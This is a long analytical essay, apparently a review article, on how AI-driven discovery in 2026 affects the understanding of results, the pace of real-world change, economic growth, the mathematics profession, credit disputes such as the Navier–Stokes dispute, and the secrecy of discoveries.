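Models could help by doing more of the explaining. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain a discovery, draw diagrams, answer questions and set exercises to test what the student had learned. Early in 2026 they knew of no practical attempt to build one, but people already use general models for parts of the job. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics in his own work. When an argument looks promising, he has two or three other models check it for mistakes before he reads it critically himself. In *The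 Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction to the hypothesis and its proof for readers with less background.

AI can also help people contest a result, and in one case it helped them examine a proof more thoroughly than most journals could have. On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written proof of it. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

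An explanation can also make people overestimate how much they understand. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance had a weaker grasp of its concepts and were worse at finding errors, without saving much time. The experiment tested AI as an assistant, and an AI tutor that made students solve new problems unaided might do better.

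If a perfect tutor cut the time a specialist needs for each of OpenAI's 722 papers from a month to a day, getting through them all would take about three working years instead of 60. But if companies then released twenty times as many papers, it would take 60 years again. People could understand more results each year but a smaller share of the total. Heidari and Mohseni accept that nobody can keep up with everything, and would start with the results that many others depend on or whose failure would do the most harm.

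## How fast the world would change

Most discoveries pass through five steps before they change anyone's life: someone has an idea, tests it, turns it into a product, gets it approved, and persuades people to adopt it. A doctor can prescribe a drug that nobody fully understands, but only after it has been tested, manufactured and licensed. Cheap computing power has so far mostly sped up the first step, so how soon people outside the laboratory notice a discovery depends largely on the other four.

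### From an idea to a patient

Ideas can arrive late even when the facts are public. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, gives this as an example of a discovery that cleverer researchers could have made sooner.

Amodei argues that tests of most drugs take so long largely because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and doctors need many patients to detect such a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Ideas that lead to more effective drugs can therefore shorten testing even if nobody reforms the trials.

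Turning a discovery into a product can take decades. Physicists found the first ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures in 1986, and manufacturers still struggle to sell products that use them. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, an economics blogger asked Claude how long 16 promising kinds of material would take to reach commercial scale. It guessed three to eight years for solid battery electrolytes, which already work in the laboratory, and 10 to 20 years for widespread use of new structural alloys. These numbers are a language model's speculation, but it is hard to dispute one of its reasons, which is that nobody wants a jet engine made from a metal with only three years of fatigue data.

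Regulators can move quickly for a product that clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. Adoption can still stall for good reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, the tool missed two thirds of cases. They argue that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes can kill.

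A long series of steps between discovery and use delays change but doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose laboratories began producing ten times as many good drugs in 2026, and each took ten years to reach patients. Doctors would see no increase until 2036, and then ten times as many new drugs every year, if trials and factories could handle them.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's forecast depends on this difference between delay and volume. He predicted that "powerful AI" would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He argued that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. The same people often make several of these discoveries, so he inferred that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He therefore thought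 millions of skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often.

He did not expect them to do it a hundred times as often, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a century of medicine includes a chain of ten discoveries that each need a year of experiments and build on the one before, the chain takes ten years no matter how many researchers work on it. Other chains can proceed at the same time.

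The CRISPR case supports Amodei's argument better than the repeat discoverers do, because scientists who succeed once get more money, better students and earlier access to new instruments, any of which could help them succeed again.

Two years later, it is too early to judge the forecast, because the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026. Current models meet some of his conditions, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software. But he also required powerful AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and to direct experiments better than the most capable people, and the agents in the Kirgis study could not yet write an acceptable paper about AI. Even if the period began this year, it would end between 2031 and 2036.

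In February 2026, Amodei said he was 90% confident of having such systems within ten years, according to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. Half of his remaining doubt was about whether skill at checkable tasks would extend to tasks that are hard to check. cpwalker objects that Amodei says little about how scientists share knowledge. Drawing on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, cpwalker argues that discoveries build on each other only where institutions help people exchange data, failures and practical experience.

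### A century in a decade

The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. They expect AI to do as much research as people within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. Total research effort would then grow at close to AI's pace.

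They calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. In their model, the rate of progress is proportional to S^0.75/A^2.4, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The power of 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and dividing by A^2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find. To make progress ten times as fast at the start, effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace, it must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. In total, effort must rise about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario it rises ten-million-fold, enough for over 300 years of progress at today's rate.

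In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, so that progress depends only on the logarithm of effort. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case is no longer clear on this assumption. Their forecast therefore depends less on how much AI can think than on how much extra thinking laboratories can use while they wait for tests.

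They reply that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow fields. This supports their claim about overall progress, but a century's progress in mathematics would change far fewer lives than a century's progress in medicine.

To show what such speed would feel like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this version, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

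Events would speed up, but people would still think, argue and vote at their present speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century while awake for only 100 minutes a day. Governments might have to deal with new weapons, AI-assisted seizures of power, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space at about the same time. Some decisions on these issues could not wait for better AI advisers, because early choices would be hard to reverse.

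### Institutions as brakes

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also consider AI transformative, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise both those who assume that superintelligence will remove obstacles and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know how to make testing faster, for example with more simulation or different rules.

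They cite Amodei's forecast as an example of assuming the obstacles away. This is a little unfair, since he lists slow experiments, missing data and legal limits in his essay, and predicts that intelligence will gradually make it possible to get round them. They and Amodei actually disagree about how much of the work of overcoming these obstacles AI can do, and how much people have to do through politics and reorganisation.

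MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow but see this mainly as a danger, while Kapoor and colleagues think it also keeps the pace of change manageable. Each view fits some technologies. A slow regulator delays a new drug because a company needs permission to sell it, but an attacker doesn't need permission to use a new weapon. Slow adoption of security fixes made attacks possible in a controlled test reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An openly available model studied fixes that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser and worked out how to attack six recent versions, at about $1,000 each.

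### Two economists on the value of ideas

Economists disagree about how much AI will add to growth partly because they study different effects. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu with Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study that found research becoming less productive. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add no more than 0.9% to total output over ten years by taking over tasks that people do now. Jones considers what would happen if AI produced new ideas, and in a 2024 thought experiment he supposed that growth might reach 10% a year.

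Automating a task raises output once, but faster discovery can keep raising it every year. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 1.5 times as large after 20 years. At 4%, which Agrawal and colleagues would already call transformational, it is 2.2 times as large, and at 10% it is 6.7 times as large.

Acemoglu left science out of his estimate because he thought AI was unlikely to make large advances in it within ten years. The proofs of 2026 have made that judgement out of date for mathematics. His total could still be right, because a theorem about waves adds almost nothing to national output.

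Jones has since become more cautious about the next few decades. In a 2026 model he built with Christopher Tonetti, automation leaves output only 4% higher than steady growth would after 20 years, and 19% higher after 40, because slow tasks limit the gains from fast ones. He also calculates that if machines became infinitely productive at all thinking work, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 50%. Like the laboratory bottleneck, this limit assumes that the remaining tasks stay as they are, and it would rise if AI's ideas led to cheap, capable robots.

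### Three possible worlds

How fast life changes depends on whether AI becomes good at research outside the checkable fields and whether people can speed up testing.

If only the checkable fields speed up, a doctor gets better software for notes and scans and more frequent interruptions for security updates, but new medicines arrive at the usual rate. A software engineer's job is transformed, while a bridge engineer gets faster calculations but no better steel. A legislator spends more time on encryption and cyberattacks, but she can still take most subjects one at a time, and she hears about major theorems mainly from the news. Acemoglu's small estimate would be plausible in this case.

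If ideas became abundant everywhere while tests stayed scarce, the doctor's patients would bring her lists of promising compounds that nobody had tried in people. If a disease had 100 good candidate drugs, each needing a trial of 300 patients, and 3,000 patients a year were willing to take part, doctors could run ten trials a year and the last drug would wait nearly a decade. The engineer would have a dozen designs for a better battery but no access to test equipment until next spring. Companies and patients would press the legislator to relax the rules, pay for laboratories, and decide whose candidates go first. The proposals of Kapoor and colleagues would matter most in this world, because each improvement in testing would allow many waiting ideas to be tested.

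With automated testing as well, treatment guidelines might change every month, faster than the doctor could read them. She would rely on software to choose among drugs whose effects over 20 years nobody could yet know. The engineer could describe a material on Monday and have a tested sample by Friday, but would then have to wait for a factory to make it in bulk. The legislator would face decisions about longer lives, new weapons and lost jobs in the same session. Amodei hopes for this world, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare for it. Some change would still be slow, because people would have to build factories and win public trust.

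### What the indicators say now

The supply of computing is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips run agents better than their raw speed suggests. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models.

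The century-in-a-decade model requires research effort to roughly double every year for ten years. Agent capacity is now growing faster than that, but much of it will go to software, customer service and email. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so laboratories will have to bid against other customers.

We can't yet use productivity and profit figures to distinguish the three worlds, because the figures lag years behind discovery. A drug candidate found this year adds costs now and sales only in the 2030s. Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the flow of work. National accounts also leave out much of what people gain from discoveries,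 such as extra years of healthy life.

Official price statistics also understate how much more AI customers are getting. Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of using AI fell by about 10% a year by the methods that statistical agencies apply to software, but by about 52% after adjusting for better quality. This doesn't necessarily mean that national productivity is much higher than reported, because when a business buys AI to make something else, the error mostly shifts measured gains from the AI supplier to the customer.

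Zhu also found that the cost per completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. The quality-adjusted figure, Zhu found, changes a lot when suspect benchmarks are excluded. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Both can be true if customers keep choosing better models that use more tokens on each task.

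### Early signs

Signs nearer the start of the chain should appear years before any change in productivity or life expectancy.

| What to watch | Only checkable fields speed up | Many ideas, few tests | Automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of AI-found drugs in phase II trials | Near the industry average | Rises | Rises |
| Price and waiting time for laboratory tests | Little change | Rise sharply | Rise, then fall |
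| Time from drug candidate to approval | Little change | Unchanged or longer | Falls |
| Regulators' use of evidence from simulations and robotic laboratories | Rare | Disputed | Routine |

Phase II trial results are the best evidence of whether AI's ideas have improved in fields where they are hard to check, because a model can easily produce more drug candidates without producing better ones. If the true success rate rose from the 40% recorded up to 2023 to 60%, researchers would need roughly 50 completed trials to have a good chance of detecting the change, and those would take several years.

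Waiting times for laboratory tests would probably change sooner. If there were more good ideas than laboratories could test, those that run experiments for other companies would have longer queues and could raise their prices within months. Queues and prices could also rise if investors excited about AI paid to test many poor ideas. Rising prices would be better evidence of good ideas if the share of tests that succeeded also rose. If prices later fell while the number of tests kept growing, automation would be the likely cause.

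## What happens to research as a profession

Mathematicians have been the first to experience what happens when discoveries become easy to make, because they don't have to wait for laboratories. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of open problems, with Claude's help, to count how many famous ones were solved each year. Between 2015 and 2025, people solved about three a year, none of them with language models. In 2026, she counted 13 claimed solutions, all of them with AI. The list depends on what Wikipedia's editors consider famous, and her 13 include a proposed theory of quantum gravity that no proof checker can confirm, but the increase is too large for these limitations to explain.

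### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, which started an argument about credit the same day. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on closely related fluid equations. They worked privately, used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and built on the ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

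The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' timelines. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge obtained their main results on 15 August and verified the first proof in Lean a week later. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and had its proof by 5 September. On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI because he had heard that the company knew of his progress. OpenAI asked him for details and offered computing resources.

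OpenAI had far more resources than the two mathematicians. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours and that its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The Pioneer reports that the participants' accounts of these private conversations differ.

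Buckmaster also asked whether his work in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could have helped the company's model. OpenAI says it did not look at his or Alpöge's data while pursuing the proof. It says de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have improved its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that once he could compare the two approaches, they appeared to be different.

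Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, relays a similar complaint, also unconfirmed, from the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun. They believe OpenAI's Astra model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions of a group theory problem that it then solved.

When two groups reach a result independently, dated drafts usually settle who was first, but they can't in these cases because one group was using the other's product and outsiders can't inspect the training data. The mathematician Olga Holtz, whom Torres quotes, points out that a Lean proof can't settle credit either.

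OpenAI's paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that this makes it impossible to tell who supplied the strategy and what the company's researchers and the agents each did. Hiring committees normally use a paper's list of authors to see who contributed what.

### Anger and a golden age

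After the announcement, Scott Aaronson wrote that he never expected to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". People could still prove theorems for pleasure or to understand them, since he was talking only about need. Two months later, Alpöge's guidance seems to have mattered to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that Aaronson may have dismissed the need for human help a little early.

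Two days after the announcement, about 150 students, postdocs and professors gathered at Berkeley to hear Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the company Axiom Math. He warned the students that their profession "might not even exist" when they graduated. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an audience so angry that Ono could not get through a single slide without questions. When he said mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid a bleak future, a student with trembling hands asked what their "very best" was. The article doesn't give his answer, as theHigherGeometer pointed out.

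The next day 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that AI companies treat open problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians solve them to gain understanding. They also complained that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) highlights the declaration's worry about education, where teachers set problems mainly to develop the abilities students need for research. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

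Some mathematicians thought the medallists had been too easy on their own profession. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he writes that universities spent decades rewarding people for publishing many papers, and now blame machines for producing papers efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, denies that mathematicians have nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration describes.

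In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that there is a crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is the only proper goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do that, and he counts himself closer to them. If he is right about his colleagues, many of them will lose the part of the work they enjoy most, even if there is plenty left to explain. His research group in Cambridge was trying to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models now prove theorems without that knowledge, and he says one of the group's main motivations has disappeared.

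In late October, mathematicians filled a lecture hall at the Royal Society in London, and over 750 more people watched online. Ben Green opened the meeting by saying that there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. James Maynard, an expert on prime numbers, expected a golden age of discovery. In *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, Ball (2026) reports that Gowers asked what mathematicians should do if AI no longer needs them. The audience applauded when someone accused the AI companies of acting in bad faith.

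One optimist, the mathematician and physicist Yang-Hui He, tells Bischoff in *Can AI make mathematics more human?* that specialists who could hardly talk to each other before can now discuss data and patterns. Another, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compares proving theorems to finding a ship's longitude, which once took great skill and won prizes. Nguyen argues that nobody mourns the old methods now that satellites do it for everyone.

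The comparison with longitude fits people who use mathematics better than people who produce it. A captain only wanted to know where the ship was, but many mathematicians also want to work out the answers themselves, and universities pay them partly because few others can. If computers took over that work, mathematics could flourish while mathematicians became worse off.

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) gives more practical reasons to expect that jobs will survive. Students still want human teachers, universities change slowly, and donors have endowed many posts specifically for mathematics. These reasons apply best to people who already have posts. An endowment protects a professorship, but it doesn't help a department choose among 300 young applicants for it.

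### What effort used to show

A published theorem could help a hiring committee judge a candidate because few people without ability could produce one. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a qualification can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, as long as able people can obtain it more easily than others, but it reveals very little when everyone can obtain it easily.

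Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong mathematicians, and 80% of the strong applicants and 10% of the others have written a good paper. Then 16 strong applicants and eight others have one, so a good paper raises the chance that its author is strong from 20% to 67%. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 70%, 19 strong applicants and 56 others have a good paper, and having one raises the chance only from 20% to 25%. The committee then has about three times as many good papers to read and learns very little from them about who is strong.

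If computers can produce them, long publication lists, intricate calculations and polished prose lose value as signals of a researcher's ability. A Lean proof doesn't restore that value, because it verifies only the theorem and not the ability of the person who submitted it. A committee can still learn a lot by asking a candidate unexpected questions at a blackboard.

Working on hard problems also trained people, whether or not they solved them. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between successive cubes are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and these go up by 6 each time. He found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you always end with the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers up to n. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand difference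 sequences much better when a teacher covered them years later.

Gowers uses the story to support the medallists' point about learning from problems, but students can also take some comfort from it. Gowers didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years earlier. A problem can likewise still train a student after a machine has solved it, provided the student doesn't look up the answer. Doctoral students are in a harder position because universities expect them to prove something new.

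Mathematics students have to be the first to solve their problem, since mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first. If a student is certain to solve a problem after three years, and a model has a 30% chance of solving it in each of those years, there is only a 34% chance that the problem will still be open when the student finishes. A cautious student would choose a problem that takes a few months, or one that no company would bother with.

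### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and checked its labels against experts' labels. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

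The study measured the range of topics by placing papers on a map, with similar papers close together, and comparing the spread of equal-sized samples of research that did and didn't use AI. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Scientists' engagement with one another's work was also 22% lower. One explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws people towards questions already well studied.

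AI probably does not account for the whole gap in output, because ambitious scientists in rich laboratories are likely to adopt new tools first. The narrowing is modest, and because the samples were the same size, science as a whole could still cover more topics if AI users write enough additional papers. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, not agents that can do research.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, Science, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. It used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each scientist began writing with a language model, then compared that person's later output with that of similar scientists who had not adopted one. Output rose by about a third on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, and by more than half on the servers for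 biology and social science. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them the most effort.

More complex prose went with a higher chance of journal publication among papers written without a language model, but with a lower chance among papers written with one. An editor who had learned to associate sophisticated writing with good science would now be misled. Some of the rise in output after scientists adopted a model might have happened anyway, since a scientist may start using one because several papers are nearly finished.

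These data end before models could prove new theorems. The later increase in mathematics looks much steeper. According to METR, combinatorics submissions to arXiv nearly doubled between January and July 2026.

### Whether more papers can slow science down

In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may slow scientific progress. The number of papers has grown exponentially for decades, while many measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. They compare using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. Overwhelmed readers fall back on famous work, which makes it harder for new ideas to get noticed. Errors spread when nobody has time to check for them. Good predictions can also lead researchers to keep a bad theory, as when ancient astronomers improved their forecasts by adding circles to a model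 with the Earth at the centre.

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, likewise warn of a "production-progress paradox" when tools automate work that people need to do themselves to understand it.

AI could increase the number of important discoveries in a field while its researchers find fewer of them. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 of them important, and its researchers have time to study 200. If they choose at random, they will find, on average, ten important papers. If AI raises the total to 5,000 papers, 100 of them important, and researchers still study 200, they will find only four.

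The best reply is that AI can also speed up the evaluation of research. If a model helped readers choose which 200 papers to study, and 20% of those were important, they would find 40 important papers. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, expect AI systems to increase science's capacity to verify ideas as well as to generate them. Another reply is that measuring progress in percentages can hide steady absolute gains.

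The mathematical results of 2026 partly support the optimists, but neither new proofs nor a proof checker gives mathematicians more time to read. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger in fields without a proof checker, because readers there also have to find the errors.

### How AI changes the questions scientists choose

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) presents an economic model in which AI can make scientists either more or less adventurous. The model places questions along a line, where nearby questions have similar answers. For example, doctors who know a drug's effect at 10 and 50 milligrams can guess its effect at 30, but the guess becomes less reliable as the gap between tested doses widens. AI can predict the effect perfectly between two tested doses if they are close enough, but it can't predict beyond the last tested dose. A scientist's reward depends on how much a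 new result improves doctors' decisions.

A simplified version leaves out the cost of research. Suppose a scientist tests a dose d milligrams beyond the highest tested so far. With one particular choice for how much accuracy doctors need, the result is worth:

d − d²/60

The first term counts the doses in between, which doctors can now make guesses about, and the second subtracts for the uncertainty of those guesses. The best step is 30 milligrams, which is worth 15. If AI can fill the whole gap, the uncertainty disappears and the result is worth the full d.

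| Widest gap AI can fill | Scientist's best step | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Scientists ignore weak AI, because it could help only with a step so short that it would be worth just 10. When AI is moderately good, they take shorter steps to suit it, and when it is very good, they take longer ones. Gans sees the shorter step as a gain in efficiency, because its result is worth more to doctors than the result of the bolder step would have been.

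The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found would fit the third row, but it fits the explanation about plentiful data equally well. Gans assumed that AI only fills gaps between human discoveries, which is no longer true in mathematics after the proofs of 2026. His model still suits tools such as AlphaFold, which extend the value of results that people obtained in a laboratory. The model also assumes that scientists are rewarded for being useful. If universities instead reward the number of papers, a scientist might take short steps however good the AI becomes.

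### Proposals for reform

Mathematicians had begun to plan for these changes before September. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) was published on 2 June, after a conference and eight months of drafting, and was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Its working group feared that AI would weaken attribution, flood reviewers with plausible but wrong arguments, and draw researchers towards questions that suit machines. The group also objected to companies announcing results in press releases before other mathematicians could evaluate them, which many people felt OpenAI did three months later.

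The group wants every paper to include a section on the tools and computing its authors used. Disclosure would help a committee judge how much a candidate contributed, but only if authors are honest. The group also holds that credit and responsibility should belong only to humans. That rule leaves no one to credit for the main ideas when researchers report that AI generated them, as those behind the new spanning tree algorithm did, though the researchers can still take responsibility for the proof.

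Formal proofs would save referees the most time. The declaration recommends that authors supply them "where feasible", and suggests that policies for AI-generated results might also require a human description of the central argument. Referees need both, because they can confirm a theorem from Lean code alone without learning why it matters. Someone also has to check that the theorem stated in the code is the one in the paper.

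Etingof and Gerovitch want to change what mathematicians are hired for. They expect an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication lists to end, and would give more credit for judgement, explanation and repairing the existing literature. Departments would choose people through talks, discussion and joint work. Doctoral students would take more oral exams, and could join research labs where people think together and check AI output. Etingof and Gerovitch also want the profession to keep a place for mathematicians who prefer not to use AI.

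Channing and Ghosh point out that committees outside mathematics undervalue people who build datasets and research software, though a good dataset can stay useful for decades after better models have replaced the ones it trained. Giving credit for this work would reward something AI depends on.

Jimenez and colleagues propose the broadest programme. Some of them built Denario, a system of cooperating agents that identified the hidden symmetries keeping certain alternative theories of gravity mathematically well behaved. The whole group wants to develop such systems further, but inside institutions that reward originality, judgement and responsibility over volume of output. Agents that run physical experiments would need explicit limits, a record of their actions, and points at which a person has to approve the next step. The researchers also warn against leaving grant and paper reviews to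 AI, which may favour proposals that resemble past successes. They fear that if AI makes expertise seem unnecessary, too few people will acquire the knowledge needed for deeper advances.

| Reform | What it would improve | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Judging a person's share of a result | False or incomplete reports |
| Formal proofs with papers | Time spent checking for errors | Credit, importance and clarity |
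| Credit for explanation | Careers for people who make results usable | Telling human explanations from a model's |
| Talks and oral examinations | Judging what a person understands | Staff time, and bias towards confident speakers |
| Credit for data and software | Work that many later projects need | Comparing it fairly with other research |

Credit for explaining proofs seems like the natural replacement for credit for proving theorems, but only until models can explain proofs well too. After that, readers will learn as little about an author from a clear written explanation as they do now from a correct proof. Oral examinations avoid this problem as long as the candidate can't use a model, so they are the most promising way to judge a researcher's ability.

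Departments have long judged applicants by their papers, partly because journals and referees did most of the assessing for them. If 300 people applied for a post and three professors spent an hour talking to each, that would take 900 hours of professors' time. A shortlist of 20 would take only 60 hours, but the department would still have to choose those 20, and departments now do that mainly by looking at applicants' papers.

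## Who controls discoveries, and which ones stay secret

Academics publish their discoveries partly because universities hire and promote them for it. A company that makes a discovery with its own chips may earn more by keeping it secret. Cunningham expects companies to do so often, because new knowledge, unlike existing knowledge, tends to be worth less to each buyer when others have it too. A patient who asks a model about a rash loses nothing if a million other patients get the same answer, but a manufacturer who buys a cheaper way to make batteries loses most of the benefit if every competitor buys it too.

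### Why a second buyer ruins the price

In Cunningham's model, people make a single good using recipes that differ in how much labour they need, and anyone with a recipe can hire other people. Suppose there are 101 bakers. Ada has the best recipe, which yields ten loaves for a day's work, and Ben has the second best, which yields eight. Ben could pay a worker up to eight loaves a day without a loss, so Ada has to pay eight. She hires everyone at that wage, and together they bake 1,010 loaves a day. Ada keeps two loaves from each of her 100 workers, for a profit of 200.

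In general, let L be the number of people, and let c₁ and c₂ be the labour needed per loaf with the best and second-best recipes. Then:

output = L / c₁

profit = (1/c₁ − 1/c₂) × (L − 1)

The best recipe alone determines output, but profit depends on how much better that recipe is than the second best. Suppose a laboratory discovers a recipe that yields 12 loaves a day.

| Who gets the new recipe | Total output | Profit of the leading baker | A worker's daily pay |
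|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,010 | 200 | 8 |
| Ada | 1,212 | 400 | 8 |
| Ben | 1,212 | 200 | 10 |
| Both | 1,212 | 0 | 12 |

If both have the recipe, they bid wages up to 12 loaves and neither has any profit left to pay the laboratory. So the laboratory sells to only one of them, probably Ada. She would pay up to 400 loaves to keep the recipe from Ben, who would pay at most 200. Exclusive sales can therefore strengthen whoever is already ahead. If the laboratory gave the recipe away, workers would get the whole benefit.

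The laboratory could also go into the baking business and avoid the problem of selling an idea. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers want to see an idea before they pay for it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay.

The case for secrecy is weaker than the model implies, because many buyers don't compete with each other. A hospital in Leeds loses nothing when one in Lyon learns the same treatment. Cunningham calls the model a sketch and notes that its results depend on whether the seller can stop buyers from passing the knowledge on.

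### What companies kept and what they gave away

Cunningham predicted in February 2026 that AI companies would use new knowledge themselves or license it to partners, rather than sell everyone access to the systems that produce it. A month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said licences and prices based on results would give the company a share of the value created in fields such as drug discovery.

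He also expects companies to spend huge amounts of compute on a few very general problems. An airline assigning crews and a school writing a timetable both have to satisfy many constraints, so a faster method would help both. A company could find the method once, at great expense, and then sell answers cheaply without revealing how it gets them.

In mathematics, companies have mostly published their results rather than kept them secret. OpenAI published hundreds of papers, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof for anyone to check. This doesn't refute Cunningham, since a company gains nothing by keeping a theorem secret and gets a great deal of attention by publishing it. His prediction about access has held up less well. Liam Price solved an Erdős problem with a model that anyone could pay to use, and outside researchers got the main ideas of their spanning tree algorithm from GPT-6.2 Astra.

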